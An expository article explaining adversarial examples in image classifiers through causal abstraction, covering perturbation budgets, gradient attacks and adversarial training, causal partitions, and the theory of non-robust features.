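# Adversarial examples as small input changes that leave human-level causal variables unchanged

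## Adversarial examples, and causal variables at two levels of detail

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so slightly that people still give it the same label, but a machine-learning model changes its answer. In the textbook case, a neural network correctly classifies the object in a photograph, an attacker changes the pixel values by amounts too small to see, and the network then classifies the object as something else, often with high confidence. With language models, the attacker changes words or characters without changing the meaning.

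Some researchers attribute adversarial examples to the geometry of inputs with thousands of dimensions. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute them to non-robust features in the training data, which are patterns that predict the label but whose correlation with it a small perturbation can reverse. Other researchers use the theory of causation to describe the attack as an intervention on fine-grained variables, the pixels, that leaves every coarse variable of the task, such as which animal the picture shows, unchanged.

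### Discovery in deep networks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported the effect in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, using image classifiers that performed well on ordinary test images. They took a correctly classified image x and searched for the smallest change r that would make the network output a chosen wrong label, while keeping all pixel values in their legal range. Solving this problem exactly is infeasible for networks of any substantial size, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of r and the network's loss for the wrong label, which grows as the output moves away from that label. The search succeeded on every network and image they tried, and they called the altered inputs adversarial examples. In one set, AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled every altered photograph "ostrich".

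Random noise causes far fewer errors than adversarial changes do. Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits whose pixel values ranged from 0 to 1. The digits became hardly readable, but about half were still classified correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Adversarial examples also transferred between networks. Those built against a network with two hidden layers of 200 units caused a 20.3% error rate in a separate network with layers of 100 units, while larger random noise caused no errors. Networks trained on entirely different halves of the data also misclassified some of the same adversarial examples, so a quirk of one training run cannot explain the errors.

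### The perturbation budget

Researchers quantify "so slightly" with a perturbation budget ε, the largest change the adversary may make, measured in some norm (a rule for the size of a list of numbers). *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definition, in which an altered input x′ is an adversarial example for a classifier f and an input x if x′ lies within distance ε of x and f(x′) either differs from f(x) or equals a wrong label that the attacker has picked.

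The most common norm is ℓ∞, the largest change to any single value. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which software divides by 255 to get a number between 0 and 1. A limit of ε = 8/255 allows each value to move up or down by at most eight steps, about 3.1% of the range, so a red value of 120 can end anywhere from 112 to 128. Any number of values can change, and in practice most do. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of attack-resistant models, uses this limit for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The other common norm, ℓ2, is the straight-line distance between the original and changed images. A limit on ℓ2 allows a few large changes or many small ones.

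The formula has no term for the true label. Stevinson and colleagues add in words the condition that a person would still classify the altered input correctly. They can check this in one artificial task, where each input is a list of amounts of evidence and the true class is the one with the largest total. They recompute the totals after every attack and count the attack only if the true class has not changed. Nobody has such a formula for photographs, so researchers keep the budget small and assume the label stays the same. That assumption fails if the budget is large enough. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an adversary who may change each pixel by more than half the range can turn any picture into a uniform grey.

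### Gradient search, and training against it

The gradient calculation used to train networks can also find an adversarial example within the budget. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, which is how much the loss would change for a tiny change in each weight. The same calculation gives the gradient with respect to each pixel value. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used this gradient for a one-step attack called the fast gradient sign method. The attack uses the sign of the gradient at each pixel value to move that value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. On ImageNet photographs, a step the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image was enough to change the answer of GoogLeNet, a deep classifier of that year.

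Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps instead. Each step is

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x(t), y)) ]

where L is the loss, θ the network's weights, y the correct label and α the step size. The symbol Π stands for the projection: any pixel value that has strayed outside the budget goes back to the nearest allowed value. The search usually begins from a random point inside the budget. (It climbs the loss, in spite of the name; the descent is on the negative of the loss.)

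Mądry and colleagues then turned the attack into a training method. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average *worst-case* loss small:

minimise over θ the average, over examples (x, y), of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here S is the set of allowed perturbations. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. In practice, one runs PGD on each batch of training images, then updates the weights using the perturbed images in place of the originals. The loss has many separate peaks within the budget, so a single search could in theory stop at one far below the highest. But when Mądry and colleagues restarted the search 100,000 times around single images, the peaks had very similar heights, which suggests that one decent search comes close to the worst case that gradients can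 find.

On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, their network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. The same design with ordinary training reached 95.2% on clean images. The method has since improved. The most robust model listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) for CIFAR-10 at the same ε reaches 93.6% on clean images and has a robust accuracy (the share still correct after a standard set of attacks) of 75.28%.

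### How tiny changes add up

Why should changes of 3% do anything at all? Goodfellow and colleagues answered with an argument about sums. Take the simplest classifier there is, a linear score: multiply each input value by a weight, add up the products, and answer "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Now let the adversary raise every input value that has a positive weight by ε and lower every value that has a negative weight by ε. Each of these changes pushes the score the same way. With n input values and an average absolute weight of m, the score moves by

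ε × m × n

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Suppose the average absolute weight is 0.01. With ε = 8/255, the score moves by 0.0314 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.96, and each value contributes only about 0.0003 on average. Any "dog" whose score was between 0 and −0.96 becomes a "cat". The ℓ∞ size of the change does not depend on n, but its effect grows in proportion to n, so larger images are easier to attack.

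Random noise does so little harm because most of its contributions to the same sum cancel. With all weights at 0.01 in size, random changes of ±8/255 typically move the score by about 0.017, which is about 55 times less than aligned changes do (55 is roughly the square root of 3,072). Goodfellow and colleagues saw the effect of this cancellation in training too. Their digit network misclassified 89.4% of fast-gradient examples. After training on random noise of the same size, it still misclassified 86.2%, while a larger version trained on adversarial examples misclassified 17.9%.

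This argument is exact for a linear model, but it may not explain deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues held that modern networks behave almost linearly because their designers choose components that are easy to train. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this directly. Many networks are piecewise linear, so the paper counted the linear pieces along a line from an image to its adversarial version. The two ends lay on different pieces, and the adversarial direction crossed more boundaries between pieces than a random direction did, which counts against the strict version of the claim.

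A looser version has held up better. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, studied untrained convolutional networks, the classic design for images, with random weights. Their proof doesn't need exact linearity, only a gradient that changes little nearby. In outline, the output at a typical input is at most some constant a in size, the gradient there has length at least C, and within a distance of 2a/C the gradient's length never drops below 2C/3. Moving that distance against the gradient lowers the output by at least 4a/3, which is enough to turn a positive answer negative. They also show that a single gradient step is enough, with probability at least 0.95. For inputs without too many near-zero values, the required change is of the order of the input's own length divided by √d, where d is the number of input values. For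 3,072 values, that would be about 2% of the length, up to a constant factor. The theorem covers networks of fixed depth with smooth activation functions and random weights, not trained ones. Still, because these networks were not trained on any data, their fragility cannot come from patterns in data.

### Causal models and interventions

*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of umbrellas and rain to distinguish statistical from causal knowledge. A statistical model records what occurs together, which is enough to infer rain from open umbrellas. Predicting that closing the umbrellas will not stop the rain requires a causal model.

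A causal model has a set of variables and, for each variable, an equation that determines its value from the values of others. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) gives the example of a room with two light bulbs and a window. The variables B₁ and B₂ record whether each bulb is on, and L records whether the room is light. Under the equation for L, the room is light if either bulb is on or daylight comes through the window. If each of these three sources is independently on or off with equal probability, the room is dark one time in eight without intervention.

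An intervention sets a variable from outside by replacing its equation with a constant and keeping every other equation the same. Unscrewing the first bulb replaces the equation for B₁ with B₁ = 0, written do(B₁ = 0). The equation for L is unchanged, and the room is now dark one time in four.

A neural network fits the definition literally. Its pixel values are input variables, each internal unit has its own equation, and the answer is the output variable. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) note in *Causal Abstraction* that an experimenter can measure and set a network's smallest variables exactly, unlike those of the weather, brains or economies.

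### Micro-variables and macro-variables

A system can often be described at both a fine and a coarse level. A litre of gas contains about 10²² molecules, whose individual motions are micro-variables. Its temperature is a macro-variable, a coarse quantity computed from many micro-variables. An abstraction map, written τ, takes each fine-grained state to its coarse one. Swapping the velocities of two identical molecules changes the micro-state but not the temperature.

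Temperature works well as a causal variable, but Rubenstein and colleagues explain that total cholesterol does not, because it is the sum of LDL, which raises the risk of heart disease, and HDL, which lowers it according to the consensus they report. Suppose a patient has an LDL of 130 and an HDL of 50, for a total of 180. A diet that adds 20 to LDL and a diet that adds 20 to HDL both bring the total to 200, but the first raises the risk and the second lowers it. This is how early trials came to contradict one another about the effect of "raising cholesterol". *Causal Models with Constraints* (2023) counts a third component, VLDL, and treats an instruction to set only the total as ambiguous, because it doesn't specify which component should change. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) goes further and argues that, for one specified set of interventions, an arrow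 between total cholesterol and heart disease would be wrong in either direction.

In a more relevant variant of the cholesterol case, LDL rises by 20 and HDL falls by 20. The total stays at 180 but the risk goes up, so someone who watched only the total would see no reason for the change.

### The pixels and the object shown

*Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) applied this vocabulary to images. Pixels are the micro-variables, and what the image shows is a macro-variable computed from them. On this account, pixels constitute the cat in a picture, as atoms constitute a table, rather than causing it. Chalupka and colleagues also define a manipulation of an image as a change to its pixels that does not change the world that produced the image. Their paper came out in the same month as the one by Goodfellow and colleagues, and the two cite each other. Chalupka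 and colleagues suggest that their training procedure could be viewed as an attempt to produce a classifier that resists adversarial examples. *CausalAdv* (2021) later described attacks explicitly in terms of intervention and blamed them on correlations between labels and "nuisance factors", properties of an image that do not affect human decisions about it.

In a photograph of a cat, "the object shown" means the cat in the picture, which is a function of the pixels. The animal that sat in front of the camera is a cause of the pixels, so editing the file cannot affect it. Editing can remove the cat in the picture, for example by pasting a photograph of a dog over the whole frame. Whether the object shown survives an attack therefore depends on the size of the change and on human vision, and the definition of an intervention does not guarantee it. When the object shown does survive, the attack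 has the same form as trading HDL for LDL while total cholesterol stays constant. The adversary sets the pixels to new values and the model's answer changes, but the object shown stays the same.

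## A formal definition of a change that the task's variables do not register

Saying that an attack leaves the object shown unchanged requires a rule for when two different arrays of pixels show the same thing. For this rule, Chalupka and colleagues choose a behaviour that images can influence, such as a person's answer to "Is there a 7 here?", and group together all the images that influence it in the same way. They write I for the image and T for the behaviour, which is either 0 or 1. T must come after the image, and the image must not depict T.

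### Grouping images by their effects

T may also depend on hidden conditions, some of which helped to produce the image. In the main example of Chalupka and colleagues, two fair coin tosses, H₁ and H₂, determine what a black-and-white image contains. The image has a vertical bar (a full column of black pixels) if H₁ comes up heads, and a horizontal bar if H₂ does. T depends on H₁ itself and on whether the image has a horizontal bar. The vertical bar has no effect on T, but it helps to predict T because it appears exactly when H₁ is heads.

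Someone who merely watches can record how often T = 0 follows each image, written P(T = 0 | I = i). Images with the same recorded chance form one cell of the *observational partition*. An experimenter can go further and manipulate the image, which leaves the hidden conditions as they are. The chance of T after a manipulation is an average over the hidden conditions in their usual proportions:

P(T | man(I = i)) = Σₕ P(T | I = i, H = h) · P(H = h)

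Images that give the same chance of T = 0 after manipulation form one cell of the *causal partition*. H₁ is heads half the time no matter which image the experimenter puts in. The chance of T = 0 is therefore ½ × 0.33 + ½ × 0, or about 0.17, for any image with a horizontal bar, and ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.66 = 0.83 for any image without one.

| Bars in the image | Chance of T = 0 when the image occurs by itself | Chance of T = 0 when an experimenter puts it there |
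|---|---|---|
| Horizontal only | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Both | 0 | 0.17 |
| Vertical only | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Neither | 1 | 0.83 |

The four observational cells merge into two causal cells. The *visual cause*, C, is the macro-variable that indicates which causal cell an image belongs to, here the presence of a horizontal bar. The *spurious correlate*, S, distinguishes the observational cells within a causal cell, here by the presence of a vertical bar. Together, C and S contain all the information about T that is in the image. An intervention on C replaces the image with one that has a different value of C and the same value of S, while an intervention on S changes S and keeps C fixed.

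If someone paints a vertical bar into an image that has only a horizontal one, a predictor trained on observations changes its estimate of the probability that T = 0 from 0.33 to 0. The true probability is still 0.33, because H₁ came up tails before the edit and the edit cannot change that result. The edit is an intervention on S that affects the predictor's estimate but not the behaviour.

Whether a feature is spurious depends on the behaviour in question. A barometer's needle correlates with the weather but does not cause it, so it is a spurious feature for the weather, yet seeing it may well cause somebody to pack an umbrella.

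### The Causal Coarsening Theorem

In the bar example, each causal cell is a union of whole observational cells. Chalupka and colleagues prove that this is the normal case. For any observational partition, almost all models of this kind that produce it have a causal partition that is a coarsening of it, meaning that the causal partition merges observational cells and never splits one. An experimenter therefore needs only one test per observational cell, or four in the bar example. Without the theorem, an experimenter might have to test every possible image, and there are about 10³⁰ black-and-white images of 10 × 10 pixels.

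"Almost all" means all except a set of measure zero, so a model whose probabilities were picked at random would be an exception with probability zero. The proof considers two images that have different effects on T. They can share an observational cell only if the model's probabilities satisfy a certain polynomial equation, and the set of solutions has measure zero.

Chalupka and colleagues construct an exception with three possible images and one hidden condition that has two values. By the probabilities they list, T = 0 follows the first and second images equally often, 22.8% of the time, when the images are only observed. When an experimenter sets the image, the figures are 23.0% for the first and 45.5% for the second. Observation hides this difference because the second image mostly occurs under the hidden condition in which it rarely leads to T = 0. Almost any small change to the probabilities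 would make the two observed rates differ.

The theorem therefore suits systems that nobody has tuned to produce such ties. Eberhardt's lecture slides, *Causal Macro Variables*, list further conditions, including that the behaviour does not feed back into the image. "Almost all" refers to models, not images, so the theorem gives no reason to think that images that fool a predictor are rare.

It also does not make experiments unnecessary. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) describes networks that read digits which differ in both shape and ink colour. An auditor who only records inputs and outputs may be unable to tell whether a network uses shape or colour. However long the records are, and whatever account the auditor chooses, some network that fits the records will disagree with that account in an average of at least 36% of the small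 interventions considered.

### Two partitions of one image space

One can apply the definition twice to the same images, first with a person's answer as the behaviour and then with a network's. (It extends easily to more than two possible answers.)

Let τ(i) be the label that people give to image i. People don't always agree on a label, and if images in the same cell had to have exactly the same label probabilities, an image that 97% of people call a cat would be in a different cell from one that 96% call a cat. Researchers therefore use broad agreement instead. For handwritten digits, Chalupka and colleagues took the majority vote of five annotators. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, assume a "labeling oracle" that assigns every image either a class or a special value for images that nobody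 can label.

Let f(i) be the network's answer, the label with the highest score. A trained classifier's answer normally depends on nothing but the image, so observation and experiment agree, and its cells are the sets of images that get the same label. An adversarial example then gives a pair of nearby images, i and i′, in one human cell and two network cells:

τ(i) = τ(i′), but f(i) ≠ f(i′)

A single pair like this proves that the network's answer is not a function of τ. If it were, some rule g would give f(i) = g(τ(i)) for every image. Then f(i) = g(τ(i)) = g(τ(i′)) = f(i′), which contradicts f(i) ≠ f(i′). So the network's answer must depend on some property of the pixels that does not affect the human label.

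Ordinary mistakes prove this too. If a network labels one photograph of a cat "cat" and another "dog", the photographs lie in one human cell but two network cells. However, they differ in many ways, such as pose, lighting and background, so nobody can tell from them which difference changed the label. In an adversarial pair, as in a controlled experiment, the perturbation is the only difference, so it must have caused the change in label. Attacks on ordinary networks succeed from nearly any starting image, so the boundaries of the network's cells must run close to nearly every image, not just the hard ones.

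An invariance error is the reverse, in which two images fall in different human cells but the same network cell. Tramèr and colleagues turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels, and models that were too insensitive still labelled it 3. A model can have either fault without the other. A program that labels every image "cat" has no adversarial examples, because it has only one cell, but it makes an invariance error whenever an edit turns a cat into something else.

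The vertical bar predicts T because H₁ influences both, which makes the bar a spurious correlate in the strict sense. An adversarial perturbation usually does not alter a correlate of this kind. An annotator who labels photographs sees only the photograph, so no hidden condition links the image to the label, and Chalupka and colleagues accordingly call standard vision datasets "already causal data". The difficulty is that the training data cover very few of the possible images. A CIFAR-10 image can take about 10⁷³⁹⁸ forms, and the training set contains 50,000 of them. A vast number of functions agree with people on those images and disagree with them elsewhere. A property of the pixels can thus predict the label across natural photographs and still have no effect on how people label an image when somebody changes only that property.

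### From interventions on pixels to interventions on macro-variables

So far τ has only assigned labels to images. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) shows that an abstraction map also determines which macro-level intervention, if any, corresponds to a given micro-level one. An intervention that sets some of the micro-variables is compatible with every micro-state in which those variables have the set values, whatever values the others take. τ maps these micro-states to a set of macro-states. If they are exactly the macro-states compatible with setting certain macro-variables to certain values, that setting is the corresponding macro-level intervention. If not, the micro-level intervention has no counterpart.

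One of their examples is a grid of 100 × 100 pixels, each black or white, with two macro-variables: the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. An intervention that sets all 10,000 pixels leaves only one state on the list, so its counterpart sets both counts to their values in that state. Suppose the adversary swaps a black and a white pixel within the upper left quarter. Neither count changes, so the counterpart sets the two counts to the values they already had.

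If someone makes one pixel in the upper half black and leaves the rest open, the upper count can be anything from 1 to 5,000. This is neither a single value nor the full range from 0 to 5,000, so the intervention has no macro-level counterpart. A pixel in the lower right quarter belongs to neither count, so setting it rules out no macro-state and corresponds to the empty intervention, which sets nothing.

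The same holds for photographs and their labels. A perturbation of the whole image that stays within a human cell corresponds to setting the label to its old value. Setting a few pixels usually corresponds to the empty intervention, because the remaining pixels can still depict anything. Setting all the pixels of a cat's head may have no counterpart, because it almost rules out labels such as "lorry" without guaranteeing the label "cat". Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, describe such interventions as partial interventions on a macro-variable. An attack on a few pixels does correspond to setting the label if we describe it as setting every pixel, most of them to their present values.

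These counterparts show how an adversarial example refutes a coarse account of a network. Suppose the coarse model has two variables, the object shown and the answer, and an equation that computes the answer from the object. The model is an abstraction of the network only if two procedures give the same result. The first sets the pixels, runs the network and reads off the macro-variables. The second translates the pixel intervention into its counterpart and runs the coarse model. For both images in an adversarial pair, the counterpart is "set the object to cat", so the coarse model gives the same answer for both, whatever its equation, but the network gives different answers.

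A modeller can avoid this problem in two ways. Beckers and Halpern let the modeller specify which interventions a model has to handle, so a coarse model that only has to handle unedited photographs may pass. Beckers and colleagues instead allow the results of the two routes to differ by a measured amount.

The instruction "set the object to cat" is ambiguous in the same way as "raise total cholesterol", because each image that people call a cat is a different way to carry it out. *Formalizing and falsifying causal pathways of rare events* (2026) therefore treats interventions on coarse variables as ill-defined until someone specifies how to carry them out at the fine level. Eberhardt avoids the ambiguity by merging micro-states only when they have the same causal effect. Under this rule, all cat images can safely be merged when the effect is a person's answer, but not when it is the network's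 answer.

A further problem is that image variables share pixels. In a *constructive* abstraction, which *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) treats as the central notion of the field, each macro-variable has its own separate group of micro-variables. The two counts on the grid break this rule because both include the upper left quarter. They can never differ by more than 2,500, and Beckers and Halpern show that no setting of pixels amounts to an intervention on the upper count alone. It may likewise be impossible to change what a photograph shows while keeping every other coarse property, such as its average brightness, unchanged.

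The human cells have to come from people's answers, collected without regard to what the network does. Otherwise, someone could defend the coarse model by insisting that any perturbation that changes the network's answer must have changed the object shown. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* explains that if an action counts as the intended intervention only when the outcome matches the model's prediction, no experiment can refute any model that fits the observations.

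### Three meanings of "unchanged"

Cells must be defined by a transitive relation, such as "has the same label". "Looks unchanged to viewers" is not transitive, even if viewers compare the two versions of an image side by side. They may be unable to tell image A from B, or B from C, although anyone can tell A from C.

A perturbation can also be easy to see without changing the label. If someone adds heavy grain to a photograph of a cat, or puts a sticker in the corner, viewers notice the change but still answer "cat". The human partition captures this sense of the word. It includes most changes that people fail to notice, but perhaps not all, since an unnoticed change could still alter the label of a borderline image.

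Finally, the variables the modeller chose may not capture a change. If the only variable is "cat or dog", replacing a Siamese with a Persian leaves it unchanged, although viewers would give a different answer if asked for the breed. A network trained to name breeds should also change its answer. Whether a changed answer is an error depends on the question, so the modeller has to choose the question before looking for adversarial examples.

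### Does the label cause the image, or the image the label?

The human-level variable can be read in two ways. It may be the thing that caused the image. *Generalization in anti-causal learning* (Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf, 2018) describes handwritten digits this way. The cause of a written 7 is a brain state, the intention to write a 7, and the class "7" is a macro-variable that covers all such brain states. Someone editing the image can't change that intention, just as they can't change the animal that was in front of the camera. Checking that the intention is unchanged is therefore useless as a test of an attack, because it would also be unchanged if the editor had turned the 7 into a perfect 4.

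The variable may instead be the judgment that the image causes in a viewer. Only tests on people can show whether a given perturbation changes that judgment. Chalupka and colleagues' definitions require this second reading because T must come after the image.

The direction of causation also helps explain why adversarial examples exist. Kilbertus and colleagues use the term "anti-causal learning" for inferring causes from effects, and they count adversarial examples among its failures. The process that turns a cat into a photograph stays the same whatever mix of animals is photographed. The inference from photograph to cat is less stable, and a tiny change in the effect can lead to a very different inferred cause. They propose searching through the possible causes by running a photorealistic renderer over a library of objects until it reproduces the image, then returning the name of the object.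 They argue that nobody could fool an exhaustive search that used a perfect renderer, because no teapot would ever render as an image of a cat with a little noise added.

The drawback of that guarantee is that an exact search would reject the perturbed photograph of a cat, since no object renders to precisely those pixels, even though people call it a cat without hesitation. To accept the photograph, the search needs a rule for when a rendering is close enough, and that rule is another guess at the human cell.

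The diagnosis is also less convincing when the labels come from annotators, because the image then causes the label. A network that predicts the label therefore works in the causal direction, where Kilbertus and colleagues expect learning to generalise well, yet networks trained on annotated photographs still have adversarial examples. One could reply that annotators infer the object from the image, so a network that imitates them still has to learn the difficult inverse. This reply seems reasonable, but it attributes adversarial examples to how hard the function is to learn rather than to the direction of causation.

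### Conditional irrelevance

Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, introduces *conditional irrelevance* to explain how a high-level theory can leave out low-level information. Fine-grained variables are irrelevant to an effect, conditional on some coarse variables, if interventions on either kind can change the effect, but interventions on the fine-grained variables that keep the coarse ones fixed cannot. Suppose a pigeon pecks at all red targets and no others. Changing a target from scarlet to blue stops the pecking, but changing it from scarlet to crimson does not, because the target is still red.

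If the pixels are the fine-grained variables and the human label is the coarse one, conditional irrelevance holds trivially for people's answers, because those answers define the label. Every adversarial example is a counterexample to conditional irrelevance for a network's answers. Woodward emphasises in *Batter (man)ing Fundamentalism* (2023) that such irrelevance is a matter of degree and depends on which effect one wants to explain.

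Woodward also allows for a weaker version, in which a few exceptional values of the fine-grained variables still matter. In a gas, for example, nearly all arrangements of molecules that share a temperature, pressure and volume behave alike, and physicists can neglect the rest because no natural process selects for them. Small random noise rarely changes a network's answer for much the same reason. But an adversary searches for the exceptions, so a coarse model that holds for nearly all perturbations can be reliable under random noise and still offer very little protection against an attack.

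### Why a norm ball only stands in for a cell

Researchers use a norm ball, the set of all images within a distance ε of a given image, in place of the human cell. Balls cannot serve as cells because closeness is not transitive. With an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, any image can be changed into any other in at most 32 steps within that limit, so a network that gave the same answer to every two images that close together would give the same answer to all images. Researchers therefore require constant answers only around particular photographs.

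A norm ball can also group together changes that alter the object and changes that don't. Tramèr and colleagues compare two changes to a photograph of a goldfinch that have the same ℓ2 size. One replaces the bird with a pineapple, and the other adds random noise too faint to see. If a network's label stayed the same under every change of that size, it would still label the pineapple a goldfinch. If the label stayed the same only under smaller changes, the noise might change it.

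Let ε* be the distance from an image to the nearest image outside its human cell. A ball around the image with radius larger than ε* contains images with other labels, so a network that gives one answer throughout the ball makes invariance errors. A ball with a smaller radius leaves out more distant images with the same label, which the network may get wrong. No radius avoids both problems if some image with a different label is nearer than some image with the same label.

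Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a better measure of distance is as hard as the original task. Suppose a measure always placed images with the same label nearer to each other than to images with a different label. Then one labelled example of each class would be enough to classify every image correctly, because the nearest example would always have the right label.

Small balls are still useful because, when ε is below ε*, every successful attack inside the ball exposes a real error. A failed attack shows much less, since most of the human cell lies outside the ball.

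## Why predictive but fragile features exist: the mathematical account

An adversarial pair shows that a network's answer depends on some property of the pixels that doesn't affect the human label. Ilyas and colleagues argue that many such properties predict the label on ordinary images, and that training makes networks sensitive to them for that reason. Their definitions cover a task with two labels, coded as y = +1 and y = −1.

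### Useful, robust and non-robust features

A *feature* is any function f that turns an input into a number, such as a score for how furry an image looks. Ilyas and colleagues shift and rescale every feature so that its mean over the data is 0 and its variance is 1.

A feature is *ρ-useful* if, for some ρ above zero,

average over (x, y) of [ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

The product is positive whenever the feature and the label have the same sign, so this average measures how well they go together. (If it is negative, −f is useful instead.)

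A feature is *γ-robustly useful* if the average stays at or above γ when an adversary picks the worst allowed perturbation δ for each input:

average over (x, y) of [ min over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

Here Δ(x) is the set of allowed perturbations. A *useful, non-robust feature* is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero, but is not γ-robustly useful for any γ of zero or more. It predicts the label on ordinary data, but the adversary can make it predict the wrong label. Enlarging Δ(x) can turn a robust feature into a non-robust one.

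Ordinary training does not favor robust features over fragile ones. Suppose a classifier outputs the sign of a weighted sum of features, and the loss is the simplest one, the average of −y times that sum. Raising the weight on one feature slightly lowers the loss by the increase in weight times the feature's usefulness, regardless of how the feature behaves under perturbation. Adversarial training computes the loss after the attack, so putting weight on a feature that the adversary can reverse increases the loss.

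### Ten thousand weak features

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) analyses a task in which the most accurate classifier is also fragile. In a version with 10,001 features, a coin toss decides the label. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each of the other 10,000 features is 0.03 times the label plus independent noise of variance 1.

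The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 features keeps the mean shift of 0.03 toward the label but shrinks the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 1/√10,000, or 0.01. The average then has the wrong sign only when the noise pushes it more than three standard deviations away from the label, so it is right about 99.9% of the time.

Now suppose an adversary can change every feature by up to 0.06. Shifting each weak feature by 0.06 against the label moves the mean of their average from 0.03 on the correct side to 0.03 on the wrong side. The strong feature goes from 1 to 0.94 at worst and keeps its sign.

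| Feature | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Usefulness | Usefulness under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weak feature | 51.2% | 48.8% | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Average of all weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.95 | −0.95 |
| Strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0.90 | 0.84 |

Combining the features more cleverly doesn't help. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with an ordinary error rate of e has an accuracy of at most 19e under this attack, so 99% ordinary accuracy allows at most 19% robust accuracy. The attack makes a +1 input whose strong feature is correct look just like an unattacked −1 input whose strong feature is wrong, so a classifier that gets one right gets the other wrong. Inputs with a wrong strong feature make up 5% of ordinary data, so a classifier with a total error of 1% can misclassify at most a fifth of them. It can therefore be right on at most a fifth of their attacked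 look-alikes, which make up 95% of the attacked data, and a fifth of 95% is 19%.

The bound also applies to the best possible classifier with unlimited data. If the weak features have a mean of at least 0.04, a standard linear support vector machine reaches over 99% ordinary accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy. Training it on the adversarial loss instead gives 95% on both. Any accurate classifier for this task has to use the weak features, so the same shift fools all of them. This may explain why attacks transfer between networks.

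Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar pattern in linear classifiers of handwritten digits. Ordinary training put weight even on pixels that were only weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training put none on pixels below a certain correlation. Ordinary training also produced a robust classifier when it used only the well-correlated pixels.

### Two Gaussian classes and two ways to measure distance

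Ilyas and colleagues also analyse a model in which two classes are Gaussian clouds of points with means μ and −μ. The clouds share a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the data vary in each direction. A learner estimates μ and Σ, then classifies a point x by the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. Dividing by the covariance amounts to measuring distance in standard deviations of the data (the Mahalanobis distance), but the limit on the adversary's changes is in ordinary ℓ2 distance. In a direction where the data vary little, a step that is small in ℓ2 distance can therefore be large in Mahalanobis distance.

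Suppose two classes differ in two independent coordinates, one wide and one narrow. In the wide coordinate, the class means are ±1 and the standard deviation is 0.5. In the narrow one, the means are ±0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.05. Both coordinates separate the classes equally well, because the means are two standard deviations from zero in each. The classifier weights each coordinate by its mean divided by its variance, so the wide coordinate gets a weight of 4 and the narrow one gets 40. The classifier is right 99.8% of the time, but a perturbation of length 0.2 can move the centre of a class to the boundary. Using the wide coordinate alone would reduce accuracy to 97.7% but increase the required perturbation to length 1.

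Their first theorem expresses the vulnerability as a formula. It gives the adversary no fixed budget but charges a price C for the size of the perturbation. The attack then raises the loss by the sum, over directions with variance σ², of

( Cσ² / (Cσ² − 1) )² − 1

This is about 0.02 when Cσ² is 100, and 3 when Cσ² is 2, so the low-variance directions account for most of the damage. For a fixed total variance, the sum is smallest when every direction has the same variance, and the two ways of measuring distance then agree up to scale.

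The second theorem describes the effect of robust training for small budgets. The learned mean stays correct, but the learned covariance becomes

Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √( (1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ² )

where I is the identity matrix and λ falls as the budget grows. With no budget, 1/λ is zero and Σᵣ equals Σ. As the budget grows, the identity matrix contributes more, as if the data were noisier in every direction than they really are. This matters most where the true variance is small. If λ is 10 in the two-coordinate example, the weights change from 4 and 40 to about 2.3 and 0.9. Reaching the boundary from the centre of a class now takes a perturbation of length 0.97, and accuracy falls to 98.1%.

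Robust training also turns the classifier's gradient towards the line between the two class means, reducing the angle between them from 79° to 14° in this example. The third theorem proves a worst-case version of this effect. The effect may explain why the gradients of robust image networks look more like the objects in the pictures, as Tsipras and colleagues observed.

### Faint effects of the object and spurious correlates

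In both models, the label generates every feature, so even the weakest feature is an effect of the label. Real photographs can also contain patterns that predict the object without being effects of it. Suppose one wildlife camera took most of the cat pictures in a collection, another took most of the dog pictures, and each sensor leaves its own faint grain. The grain predicts the animal because both depend on the camera's location, unlike the fine texture of the fur, which the animal itself produces.

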